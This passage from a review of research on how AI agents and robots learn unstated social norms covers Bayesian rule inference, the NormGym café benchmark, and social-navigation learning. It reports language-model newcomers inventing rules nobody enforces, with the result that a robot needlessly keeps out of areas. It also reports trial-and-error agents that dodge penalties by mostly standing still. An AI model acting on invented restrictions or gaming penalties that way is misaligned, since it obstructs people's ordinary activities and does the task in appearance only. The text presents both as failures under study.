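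The protection depends on how accurately the newcomer judges what people want. If nobody likes apples but the newcomer assumes people would take half of them, ten untouched apples would make it 97% sure of a rule that does not exist. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer was unlikely to make this mistake, because every agent in the orchard valued an apple equally. A sanction would also help, because it directly identifies something the community does not allow, whereas compliance only narrows down the candidate rules (*NormGym*, 2026).

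### Treating each rule separately

A newcomer with 68 candidate rules faces 2⁶⁸ possible sets of rules, or about 300 billion billion, which is too many to calculate a probability for each. Oldenburg and Tan therefore use a mean-field approximation, in which the newcomer updates the probability of each rule separately, as if no other rule could be in force.

The shortcut of updating each rule separately causes trouble when rules overlap. Suppose the newcomer is considering "do not take a neighbour's apples" and "keep off a neighbour's land". Each rule starts at a probability of 5%, and people would leave 95% of the apples if either or both were in force. After ten untouched apples, updating the rules separately raises each to 97%. A calculation over all four combinations gives each rule a probability of about 51%, and only 2.5% to both being in force, because either rule alone is enough to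 explain why people left the apples.

### What the newcomer learned

In the main experiment, the newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five of the 68 rules. On average across 13 runs of 300 steps each, it learned 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were real. It therefore ended up believing in about four real rules and nine false ones, each with at least 95% confidence.

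More watching made this worse. After 75 steps, 47% of the rules the newcomer had inferred were real, although it had found only a quarter of the real ones. When the experienced agents followed just one rule, the newcomer still inferred about nine false ones, so most of its mistakes do not depend on having many rules to learn.

Oldenburg and Tan trace some of these false rules to overlap. Others came from situations that never arose. For example, the newcomer decided that agents must not move when more than 55% of the river is dirty, a level the river never reached because the other agents regularly cleaned it first. Language models also learn too much, but for different reasons. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found in *Reading the Room* that the models copy a group's idiosyncratic habits along with the rule it enforces.

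The newcomer did not learn that the farmer had a duty to pay the cleaner, and its average belief in that rule was still only 0.4 after 300 steps. The farmer paid in apples but had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to hand them over, and often failed. The newcomer could not distinguish an agent that tried to pay from one that did not have to. People often can, because they notice the attempt. On a care home ward where staff are too busy to answer every call bell promptly, for instance, a robot would need the same ability to learn that they are supposed to.

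Oldenburg and Tan contrast the 300 steps with the millions that model-free learners needed in other researchers' earlier experiments. A model-free learner forms habits by trial and error, without predicting what its actions will lead to. The comparison is uneven because the Bayesian newcomer had a list containing every true rule, an accurate model of the orchard and a full view of what everyone did. A model-free learner has to learn from experience instead. The Bayesian method also needs more computation at each step, but it is still useful where observations are scarce and a designer can write the list, as in a dining room with three meals a day.

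### Passing the rules on

Oldenburg and Tan also tested whether rules persist as a community's members change. They put six agents in the orchard, two in each role, and only three of the six knew the rules at the start. When an agent died at the end of its fixed lifespan, a successor with the same role replaced it, again starting with a probability of only 5% for every rule.

The prohibition on picking too many apples persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The obligations disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps, twice as long as the newcomer had needed to learn most of them in the main experiment. Everyone obeys a prohibition, so a young agent could learn it from five others, whereas a young cleaner could learn a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner.

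The experiment's design probably contributed too. The agents drew a new set of rules every ten steps, and an agent stopped cleaning the river if its new set did not include that duty. Older agents therefore often failed to demonstrate the obligation to younger ones. People rarely forget a duty while carrying it out, so this experiment may exaggerate how fragile obligations are.

### Rules that nobody started with

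In another experiment, groups of three learners shared the orchard with no experienced agent to follow. When one learner tried following a rule, the others took its restraint as evidence that the rule existed. This made them more likely to follow the rule too, which gave the first learner evidence for it in turn. Within 300 steps, the groups agreed on several rules without any punishment.

Some of these rules were useful. In about 61% of the runs, the agents agreed that egalitarians should clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty. But in about 46% of the runs, they agreed not to move when facing east. (The paper prints these figures as 0.61% and 0.46%, but one run out of 13 is 7.7%, so they must be proportions.) If several robots with this design worked in the same home and watched each other, they could share a rule that no resident had ever followed.

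Oldenburg and Tan write that agents can converge even if their beliefs initially diverge. In this experiment, however, all three agents began by giving every rule the same low probability, and differed only in the rules they happened to try. The experiment did not test whether agents that began with firm, opposite convictions would converge.

In *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to keep out useless rules. They based their simulation on records from a vertigo clinic in Rostov-on-Don, where two protocols required doctors to use three standard tests and attend regular teaching sessions. The simulated doctors chose among these protocols and six invented rules, and occasionally tested their beliefs by acting on them. With 20 agents, average belief in the two real protocols reached 0.87 and 0.80.

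The check worked partly because the simulation rewarded agents for following the real protocols and penalised violations. The check makes sense in a clinic, where a rule should help patients, but in a dining room it might remove the rules a newcomer needs to learn. For example, keeping a particular chair for Mark has no practical benefit, so a robot that tested the rule by how well lunch went might discard it.

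### When the context is unclear

The agents in the orchard always know what situation they are in, but a robot often does not. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, presents a method for learning norms that hold only in a certain setting, such as a library, when the learner may be unsure which setting it is in.

To see how much norms depend on the setting, the researchers showed 100 people pictures of everyday scenes and asked what one is supposed to do there. Of the seven most common answers for each of eight scenes, 95% applied to only one scene. For things one is allowed to do, the figure was 84%.

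The learner attaches two numbers to each norm. The lower one measures the evidence for it, and the upper one is 1 minus the evidence against it. With no evidence, the interval runs from 0 to 1. Each new piece of evidence shifts both ends:

new value = (1 − *p*) × old value + *p* × evidence

Here *p* is the weight given to new evidence, and the evidence counts as 1 if it supports the norm and 0 if it contradicts it. If *p* is 0.1 and one person indicates that talking is allowed, the interval becomes 0.10 to 1. If the next person indicates that it is not, the interval becomes 0.09 to 0.90. A single probability of 0.5 could mean that the learner has seen nothing or that people are evenly split, but an interval is wide in the first case and narrow in the second. A robot could use the width to decide when to ask somebody.

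For the test, another 360 people judged whether various actions were allowed in the scenes. Two simulated agents received their answers one at a time while moving from a library into a boardroom. One agent always knew which room it was in, and the other became unsure near the door:

| Action | People who said it was allowed | Agent sure of the room | Agent unsure near the door |
|---|---|---|---|
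| Talking in the library | 42% | 0.27–0.64 | 0.57–0.78 |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | 0.62–1.00 | 0.69–0.91 |
| Walking in the library | 91% | 0.57–0.94 | 0.45–0.67 |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | 0.21–0.57 | 0.33–0.55 |

The unsure agent counted the answers it received near the door towards both rooms. This gave it more data for each room, so its intervals are narrower, but all four miss the true figure. The other agent's four intervals are wider, and all contain it. The formula narrows the interval with each clear piece of evidence, whether or not that evidence belongs to the room in question. A narrow interval shows that the learner has a lot of data, but a robot should not assume the data are relevant.

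These agents also had an easier task than a robot in a real library, because they learned from people's opinions of what is allowed. Sarathy and colleagues suggest treating behaviour in the same way, so that a person who is quiet in a library counts as endorsing a norm of quiet. But that person may be quiet because there is nobody to talk to. The method has no model of what people want, so it cannot account for cases like this, or for apples left untouched because nobody likes them.

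### When the real rule is not on the list

A Bayesian learner can only choose among the candidate rules it has. Suppose that people leave a neighbour's apples alone on Sundays and take half of them on other days, but the newcomer's list contains only a rule against taking them on any day. In a typical week with one apple a day, it sees four apples left alone and three taken. This multiplies the odds of that rule by 1.9⁴ × 0.1³, or 0.013, and its probability falls from 5% to below 0.1%. The newcomer concludes that taking apples is allowed and does so on Sunday, with no sign in its calculations that the correct rule was missing from its list.

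A designer could add the day of the week to the features, but each added feature multiplies the number of candidate rules. Many of the new rules would overlap, which the mean-field approximation handles badly. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that language models could provide the priors, which would let a newcomer concentrate on the kinds of rule people tend to have. This should help with learning rules about Sundays, since many communities treat them differently from other days, but not with a rule as local as the one about Mark's chair.

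### When the community is divided

A newcomer that assumes everyone shares the same rules can pool its observations of different people, but if the assumption is false, pooling can make it very confident in the wrong answer. Suppose half of the neighbours follow the apple rule and the other half have never heard of it. Together they leave 72.5% of the apples. Overall, the apples they take lower the odds of a rule more than the apples they leave raise them, so the newcomer eventually becomes almost certain that there is no rule. If more than about 63% of the neighbours followed the rule, the newcomer would become almost certain that it applied to everybody. In either case, the newcomer would not discover that the neighbours are divided, however long it watched.

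The orchard rules can apply only to those who look like cleaners, a division that an agent can see. The newcomer then has fewer people to learn each rule from. A division without visible signs is harder to notice, as in a care home where some residents keep their own chairs and others sit anywhere. To do so, the newcomer would have to consider how widely a rule applies, as with the rebukes for humming at one table. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, a study of adults, suggests that people may limit norms to certain groups because the evidence supports doing so, and not only because they are biased against outsiders.

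In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) extended constraint inference to people who want different things. They simulated travellers crossing a grid. Some preferred grass and others preferred rocks, but none could enter water. The algorithm grouped 20 unlabelled routes by the preferences they suggested, much as another algorithm did with the Swiss rail survey, and marked squares as forbidden if that made the routes more probable.

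The algorithm's average squared error in inferring which squares were forbidden was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two existing methods. Separating the two types of traveller probably accounts for little of this improvement. When Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm with and without this separation, the error was 0.023 with two types and 0.027 with one, and results varied from run to run by more than that difference.

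The algorithm also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because no traveller had crossed them, like the newcomer who saw nobody take apples that nobody wanted. As with Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, a single trespasser is enough to keep it from finding a rule. It still assumes that the same prohibitions bind everyone, which is false in a divided community.

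## Entering a community whose rules are hidden

The newcomer in the orchard only had to work out which rules on a list of 68 candidates were real. Nobody can write such a list for every ward, office and café a machine might enter. To fit in without one, a machine needs normative competence, the ability to find out from interaction what a community enforces and to act on it.

Language models have read about many communities, which makes them promising newcomers but also hard to test. A model that lines up in a simulated shop may have worked out the shop's rule, or it may just be recalling that people queue. Researchers therefore invent norms that no model can have read about, such as a rule that the queue must zigzag, or that everyone must write "drendal" instead of "and". These arbitrary norms, also called "silly rules" in the literature, serve no material purpose, but the community still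 enforces them.

### Where silly rules came from

Before these tests, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) asked in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* what a machine would learn by watching the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, make arrows. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making arrows, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. An agent that used IRL to find out what makes an arrow work might sensibly leave out the smoke and the dark feathers. Its arrows would then resemble those of the one man in the village who uses bright feathers. The others mock him, and he does not socialise with them.

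Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also suggested why groups might benefit from arbitrary rules. In their simulations, members benefit from belonging to a group only if enough of them punish violations, but nobody can see directly how many would. Important rules come up rarely, and each arbitrary rule gives members more chances to see whether bystanders enforce anything. If nine occasions in ten involve an arbitrary rule, members get ten times as much evidence for the same number of important occasions. Groups with many arbitrary rules that were easy to uphold kept more of their members after a false alarm about enforcement, and broke up sooner when enforcement really had declined. When the rules were harder to uphold, the groups with the most of them collapsed first.

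*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studied taboos in simulated agents that learn by trial and error. The agents foraged for 24 kinds of berry, one of them poisonous. The poison took effect only 100 steps after a meal, and groups without any taboo never learned to avoid it. In groups where the poisonous berry was taboo, an agent that ate it changed colour, and the others could earn points by zapping that agent. These groups learned to avoid the berry, and did so better when a harmless berry was taboo as well, probably because the agents got more practice at punishing. The extra taboo raised the group's total score only in the middle of training. Because the simulation marked offenders, the agents never had to work out what counted as an offence.

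The agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) had to learn their group's norms from a public record of every sanction in the group. Each agent used the record to train a classifier, a program that sorts conduct into approved and disapproved. The agent then received a bonus for punishing conduct that its classifier labelled as disapproved, and a penalty for punishing anything else. Groups of these agents coordinated better than groups without the classifier, but the advantage was smaller when each agent could learn only from sanctions it had witnessed.

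Some groups settled on planting blue berries, although every member preferred either red or green. The advantage of having classifiers also faded if the classifiers kept learning throughout. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that once everybody stops doing something forbidden, nobody gets punished for it, and the classifier stops recognizing it as forbidden. A newcomer to a well-behaved community has a similar problem, because it arrives after the punishments it could have learned from have stopped.

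### A café with an unstated rule

*NormGym*, published in November 2026, describes a test in which a newcomer has to discover one hidden norm while going about its business. The researchers wrote 50 norms in four families:

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Leave only through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag |
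| Allocation | 11 | Where you may sit depends on the colour of your shirt |

The newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café with up to nine scripted agents. It has two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. It can break the norm, but any agent that does so gets a red cross for one step, which everyone can see. One of the scripted agents does not know the norm, so there are always violations to observe. At every step, the newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. Reaching both goals earns 20 points, and a single violation loses 20.

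The researchers then freeze the newcomer's last statement of the norm and give it six new episodes. Three take place in the café, with different starting positions and goals, and three in another layout, such as a library or a pharmacy. In every episode, the shortest route breaks the norm, so a newcomer cannot comply by luck. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without violating the norm.

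| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success in other layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, knowing the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| People, best result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

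The best models had little trouble with the errands themselves. Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals in the café. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when the researchers told it the norm, so it failed mostly because it hadn't learned the norm rather than because it couldn't follow it.

The human figure is less informative than it looks. Fifty people each tried two norms out of a set of 25, which makes about four attempts per norm, and the researchers report only the best one. Suppose, as a simplification, that an attempt either succeeds or fails, and that each person has a 40% chance. The chance that at least one of four people succeeds is then

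1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87

or almost exactly the reported figure. A typical person may therefore do no better than the best models. The researchers say they included people to check that the tasks were solvable, which the figure does show, and not to measure average human ability.

Claude Opus 5 transferred norms fairly well within a community, succeeding in 83 of 150 episodes in the café and 77 of 150 elsewhere. A norm stated in words, such as "leave through the left door", applies in any building with a left door. The researchers also trained agents by trial and error, for a million steps per norm. The better version succeeded in 12.7% of episodes in the café and only 2.0% in other layouts. These agents avoided penalties largely by standing still, on more than half of all steps. When the researchers removed the penalties, the agents completed nearly every errand in the café but usually broke the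 norm on the way.

### Learning from one's own violations

To see how the language models learned, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how closely each model's stated belief matched the true norm at every step. Human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of these ratings. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking the norm and getting crosses for it.

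Beliefs improved most after a model's own violations, less after it saw another agent get a cross, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Most people who took the test said they had relied on watching others, or equally on that and their own experience. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed from step 40 to step 96 that agents must not move when someone from another group was within six squares. During that time it saw other agents make 173 such moves without getting a cross, but it revised this belief only after one of its own moves drew a cross.

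The model's memory held just ten steps, but ten steps would have contained about 30 of those moves. Even if the community had punished only one violation in ten, the chance of 30 in a row going unpunished would be

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

so a careful observer would have dropped the belief long before step 96.

The prompts may explain part of the difference between sources of evidence. According to the appendix, the newcomer was told in text when it had just received a cross, whereas other agents' crosses appeared in the picture. The notes on past steps also recorded whether the newcomer had been sanctioned, and kept a few older steps on which it had been. Other agents' crosses were probably easier to miss and to forget. The researchers could check this by describing every agent's crosses in the same words. This difference in the prompts would not explain why the models learned so little from compliance.

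The models also inferred norms that did not exist. When the researchers broke Claude Opus 5's final beliefs into separate rules, 43% of the rules were invented and another 29% only repeated the instructions. For one queueing norm, it correctly described where to stand but added a compulsory route to the exit and several areas to keep out of. The orchard newcomer made the same kind of mistake. Joint success hardly penalises invented rules, because a newcomer that obeys them still scores full marks if it reaches its goals. In a care home, though, a robot that needlessly avoided half the lounge would soon become a nuisance.

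### Training the skill

The researchers then tried to improve a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of a task). They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, always within the same family. In the exercises, the model had to pick the true norm from a list, choose a permitted action, and judge whether another agent's move broke the norm.

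The untrained model never achieved a joint success. The best training combined choosing actions with judging moves, and raised the joint success rate to 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes). The model also got better at completing its errands, but that cannot fully explain the gain, because training on choosing actions alone improved errands about as much and produced only one joint success.

The model learned the exercises. After the combined training, it judged 83.6% of moves correctly under norms it had never trained on, up from 53.4% before; guessing would have given 50%. It could therefore use a record of other agents' conduct when a question required it to. In the café, where no question required this, it still hardly changed its beliefs after watching others. A larger model might transfer the skill better, but the researchers did not fine-tune one.

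### A debate that goes quiet

A red cross shows which step was wrong, but people often react less clearly, by ignoring someone or leaving them out. In an October 2026 study, Wynn and colleagues built a community that sanctions norm violations this way. Two language-model agents discuss difficult exam questions with a newcomer, a weaker model that gets more answers right when it can read their reasoning. The two agents share their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message followed a hidden norm. Otherwise, they reply "No response."

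All 48 norms were about how to write a message. Some required a symbol, such as a tick or a star. Others set the number of paragraphs, or required an invented word at the start, at the end or in place of an ordinary word. The newcomer mostly watched at first, and gradually took part more often over the 50 questions.

Simply remembering earlier discussions did not help much. A newcomer with a record of its last ten debates largely failed to follow the norms, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model. It answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. Wynn and colleagues then added what they call a normative module, a separate component that revises each message before the newcomer sends it. They compared four designs:

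| Module | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to match past conversations between community members |
| Infer + Edit | Writes down the norm it finds in those conversations, then edits the message to comply |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member believes the norm is, and combines the estimates |
| Contrastive | Compares members' messages with newcomer messages that met with silence |

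All four helped, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the model inside the module. Messages complied 68.5% of the time on average with Gemma 4 31B, compared with 35.8% for Qwen3 8B and 34.5% for GPT-5 Nano. With Infer + Edit, compliance was 63.3% for Gemma and only 5.9% for Qwen, probably because a wrong description of the norm affects every later edit.

Direct Edit was the most successful design on average, at 61.4%. It never states a norm and doesn't consider who was ignored. Copying evidently works well when the norm is the only unusual thing about a community's messages.

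These percentages also depend on how hard each norm is to follow. Norms that required adding something in one place did best, at 60.8%, while norms about an exact number of words or paragraphs averaged 17.2%. A newcomer may work out that "true" has to appear exactly twice and still miscount, or it can comply by accident with a norm such as writing at least three paragraphs. Other differences are harder to explain this way. Qwen3 8B with Direct Edit began its messages with "gramblix" 62.0% of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time under an otherwise identical norm, although a newcomer that had learned the rule should be able to follow it with either word.

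### Copying habits along with norms

In another experiment, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. The norm might be to include a smiley face, while one member also wrote everything in lower case. An observer could tell the habit from the norm because members without the habit still got answers.

The modules copied the habits anyway. Modules that followed the norm better also copied more habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. This is called over-imitation, and children do it too. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which use members' reactions, over-imitated somewhat less. In one community where the norm was to include a lightning symbol, the Theory of Mind module inferred that every message needed the lightning symbol, a star, and the words "side" and "velmish".

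Wynn and colleagues next made copying a disadvantage by limiting messages to 200 words and giving members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. Preschool children copy fewer useless steps when copying puts them at a disadvantage, and a selective newcomer would likewise have skipped the sonnet. But both accuracy and compliance fell sharply, by more than half with Gemma 4 31B. The researchers take this as a sign that the modules kept copying. The evidence is indirect, because the sonnets also cluttered the conversations and may have made the norm harder to spot. Counting the habits the modules copied before and after the limit would show whether they kept copying.

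Language models also copy outside the laboratory. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied AI agents that left messages for each other on a public wiki. When there were two ways of writing something, an agent used each about as often as it appeared on the page in front of it. If half of a community's messages showed a habit, an agent following this rule would show it about half the time, whether or not anybody cared about it. The agent would also break a norm about as often as it had seen the norm broken in the messages it read.

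There may be a similar reason why sanctions teach so little. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why small language models repeat an action they have just seen fail. The record of the failure contains the action, and the models tend to copy what they have read, so they favour that action over alternatives that the record doesn't contain. A transcript of somebody breaking a norm would have the same effect. However, the models in that experiment had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the much larger models in the café did learn from their own violations, so copying can be only part of the explanation there.

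GPT-5.6 Sol did better in a similar check. *NormGym* retested it on eight norms that it had handled perfectly, this time giving all the scripted agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every step. The model still succeeded every time on six of them. On one of the others, it decided that the pauses were about queueing and right of way, and missed the real norm about a door. This is evidence that a strong model does not always confuse habits with norms, but it is limited because the test used only norms the model had already mastered, and a newcomer that copied a harmless pause would usually still have counted as successful.

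The two studies used mostly different models, so differences in capability may explain part of the disagreement. Neither tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which are newer and stronger than any model in either study. The best models may therefore already do better than the 55.3% that Claude Opus 5 achieved.

### Would the same models fail on real norms?

Real norms are often arbitrary too. Leibo and colleagues treat this as a basic fact about norms, because different societies can have opposite standards that work equally well. A model that cannot learn from watching others would have to sit in Mark's chair to learn that it is his. The café is easier than a real community because it has one norm, which never changes, and every violation draws an immediate, clear sanction. In a real community, people overlook violations, frown at things that have nothing to do with the newcomer,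 and disagree with each other. A model that struggles in the café seems unlikely to do better in a care home.

Real norms, however, are easier to guess than arbitrary ones, because a language model's training data describes plenty of similar norms, including much national etiquette. Using that knowledge as a prior, as Oldenburg and Tan suggest, can greatly reduce the number of observations needed. In the orchard, each apple left alone multiplied the odds that a rule existed by 1.9. A newcomer that gave the rule a prior of 20%, because people often have rules like it, would need seven such observations to become 95% sure. With a prior of 1%, it would need twelve. Testing models on arbitrary norms deliberately removes this advantage, so it may understate how well they would learn real ones, such as where residents leave their walking frames.

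Success rates for different families of norms offer a rough check on whether familiarity helps. Access norms, which govern which door to use, resemble real ones, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 69.4% of access episodes in the café, compared with 48.5% for procedure norms, such as moving only on even turns. But GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse on procedure norms when it already knew the norms (84.8%, compared with 100% for access), so procedure norms are partly just harder to follow. Queueing is also familiar, yet GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on only 20.8% of episodes with an oddly shaped queue, and knowing how people normally queue may have misled it.

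Newcomers to real communities can also ask questions, and members often explain what went wrong, whereas neither test gave the newcomer a direct answer. The nursing assistant in Vienna told Mrs Miran that only leftovers remained, which is more informative than a red cross. A robot that could ask "Does anyone sit here?" would not need to infer the answer from a week of lunches.

People may also learn many norms through a slower process that these tests don't examine. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state and keep in mind as they act, from implicit ones, such as how far apart to stand, which enter long-term memory through experience. The language-model newcomers in the café had 200 steps to state the norm, which is explicit learning. A model might learn norms it could never state if its developers kept training it on one community's conduct. The trial-and-error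 agents learned in roughly this way and did badly, but they started with no knowledge of people.

A model that fails to learn arbitrary norms may therefore also struggle with customs that differ from what it has read, but this failure doesn't reliably predict how it will handle familiar ones. A newcomer most needs to learn the differing customs on the spot, and a guess that is usually right can delay that learning. For example, a model that expects residents to sit anywhere may be right in most homes but slow to notice that it is wrong in Mark's. Researchers could measure this effect by placing the same model in communities with familiar norms, reversed versions of those norms, and invented norms, then comparing how much evidence it needs in each.

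## Robots that learn how people walk and pass

A newcomer cannot deduce which side of a corridor to keep to, because either side works as long as everyone agrees. But this norm is much easier to observe than a hidden café rule. Every time two people pass each other in a corridor, they provide an example, and an overhead camera can record thousands of people in a day.

Roboticists call the problem of moving considerately among people social navigation. Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms*, propose ways to measure whether a robot keeps the norms involved. They record, for example, how much of the time it is within 1.2 metres of somebody, how often its path is about to cross someone else's, and on which side it passes and overtakes. To learn such norms by watching, a robot needs features that reflect them:

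| Norm | What the robot has to measure |
|---|---|
| Keeping a distance | How far away the nearest person is |
| Passing side | Whether an oncoming person is to its left or its right |
| Yielding | Who will reach a narrow gap first, and where there is room to wait |
| Not cutting through a group | Who is with whom, or what they are looking at |

Wang and colleagues do not separately measure the last norm, not passing between people in a group. They reason that people in a group usually stand so close together that a robot cannot go between them without breaking the distance rule. This holds for two people 1.5 metres apart, because a robot midway between them is 0.75 metres from each. But if they are talking across a hallway 3 metres wide, the robot can drive between them without coming within 1.2 metres of either.

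### From walking paths to a map of costs

A robot can use maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward function from recordings of people walking. Route planners usually work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The robot divides the floor into small squares, calculates a cost for each from its features, and looks for the route to its destination with the lowest total cost. The costs change as people move.

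Suppose that a robot in a care home corridor records 100 meetings between two people, with equal room on both sides, and that 90 pairs pass on the right. If passing on the left has an extra cost *c*, the method estimates it as

*c* = ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.2

If each metre of travel adds a penalty of 1, the robot will then take a detour of up to 2.2 metres to pass on the right. As with the dining chairs, it can learn this only if a designer has included the passing side as a feature. Yildirim, Suzer and Ugur (2024), in *Learning Early Social Maneuvers for Enhanced Social Navigation*, see this as a general weakness of IRL, because choosing the features in advance moves the designer's assumptions from the reward to the features.

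In *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baghi and Dudek (2021) trained a simulated robot on overhead video of pedestrians on a university campus. They converted each person's position in the video to a position on the ground. They replayed the recording in a simulation, removed one pedestrian at a time, and gave the robot that person's starting point and destination. The robot used the neural-network form of maximum entropy IRL to learn a reward that depends on the direction of its goal and the positions and movements of people nearby.

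Baghi and Dudek tested the robot on another campus recording and one from a quieter pavement. In both, it came within 1.2 metres of people less often than the pedestrians it replaced. They think this may be because many pedestrians were walking in groups, while the robot was alone. If so, a robot that aimed for the average distance between pedestrians would come too close to strangers.

For comparison, the researchers trained a robot on a hand-written reward. It came close to people more often than the pedestrians did, and it did not learn to avoid collisions. However, this reward penalised closeness only within 40 centimetres, so it gave the robot no reason to stay 1.2 metres away. The result is therefore weak evidence against hand-written rewards in general. The replayed pedestrians also could not step aside for the robot, as people do when they pass each other.

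### Writing the side in by hand

In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Chen, Everett and colleagues doubted that robots should copy human paths in detail, because those paths vary widely between people and even between runs. They argued that it is easier to specify what a robot should not do. Their simulated agents earned a reward for reaching their goals and lost points for collisions. To make the agents pass on the right, the researchers added a penalty whenever an oncoming agent was 1 to 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to the right. They added similar penalties for crossing and overtaking, and mirror-image versions produced agents that kept to the left.

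In tests with two agents, the penalties had a clear effect:

| Training | Passed on the right | Crossed by the right-handed rule | Overtook on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No side penalty | 90% | 68% | 37% |
| Right-handed penalty | 98% | 85% | 83% |
| Left-handed penalty | 2% | 15% | 14% |

Agents without the penalty developed their own convention. They passed on the right and usually overtook on the right as well, which mixes the two human systems. Following the right-handed rules delayed agents by only about 0.04 seconds on average. Right-handed training worked less well in tests with four agents, with figures of 88%, 71% and 70%.

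Chen and colleagues then put the right-handed version on a real robot, which drove at walking pace through a busy university building. About ten people a minute came within 2 metres of it, and the safety driver never had to take over in ten runs. The researchers say the robot generally respected social norms, but they don't report how often it passed on the correct side.

If a robot only needs to know which side to pass on, it is hard to improve on having the designers choose. They knew that people in North America keep right, so they only had to choose between a keep-right and a keep-left version. Learning from observation becomes worthwhile when nobody can tell the designer the rule, for instance on a hospital ward where staff with trolleys always keep to the window side.

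### Learning to wait at a doorway

Yielding is harder to write down, because the robot has to decide when to stop, where to stand and when to move again, all of which depend on the shape of the room. In *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to teach yielding from just 15 demonstrations by human experts. In their simulation, a robot and a person approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, and only one can go through at a time.

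The robot receives an overhead picture of the scene, divided into a grid of 60 by 60 squares, each 10 centimetres wide. It also receives its own destination and recent path, and the person's recent path, speed and heading. A neural network uses these inputs to assign a reward to every square. The robot plans a route ten squares ahead, which is at most a metre, and replans every 0.2 seconds. A standard collision-avoidance program called ORCA then steers it along the route.

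Fifteen demonstrations left much of the floor unvisited, so Kathuria and colleagues added artificial demonstrations that started at random points near the robot's position. They also marked where an expert had waited for more than three seconds. Without these marks, a route of fixed length would always appear to move forward, and the robot could not learn to stand still.

The artificial paths introduced a new problem. They left small bumps in the reward map, and a robot could get stuck on a square that scored slightly better than its neighbours. The researchers therefore penalised differences between nearby squares. If two squares differ in reward by Δ, the penalty is

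Δ² × exp(−Δ²/2*σ*²)

multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the squares get farther apart. The constant *σ* sets how large a difference counts as a bump. If *σ* is 1, a difference of 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 0.22, while a difference of 4 incurs only about 0.005. Training therefore smooths out small bumps but leaves sharp edges, such as the one between the floor and a wall.

Kathuria and colleagues tested the robot five times on each of 13 new combinations of starting points and destinations. ORCA, following the shortest route, got stuck face to face with the person in all but three combinations. A version with a hand-written rule, which returned to its starting point after ten seconds of deadlock, succeeded about 82% of the time. Deep IRL without the smoothing did about as well, and the smoothed version succeeded about 92% of the time. When deadlock was possible, the hand-written rule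 also added roughly 20 seconds to the person's journey and 30 to the robot's, because the robot detected the problem only after blocking the doorway.

The advantage in success rate amounts to six or seven of the 65 runs, all in the same simulated room. Wang and colleagues found that published navigation programs can perform much worse when the scenario changes only slightly, so the robot might do much worse at another doorway. The simulated person never gave way, so the robot could get through only by waiting. Real communities have rules about who goes first, such as the older person or whoever is carrying something. To learn those rules, the robot would need demonstrations in which the right of way changes, and features that show why.

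The demonstrations also came from people who were showing how a robot should behave, which may differ from how they walk themselves. This may be an advantage, because people might expect a robot to wait for a resident at a doorway even where residents do not wait for each other.

### Seven sites seen from above

A robot that learns from one campus cannot distinguish local habits from widespread ones. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, therefore recorded people and robots at eight sites in Germany, Japan, Singapore, Spain and the United States. They report seven types of robot in their summary but only five visually distinct ones in the body of the paper. People steered the robots, which recorded 29 hours from their own point of view. Overhead cameras at every site except the Spanish one added 43.5 hours, and people corrected the automatic tracking.

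| Country | Sites with overhead cameras | Hours | Walking paths | Usual passing side |
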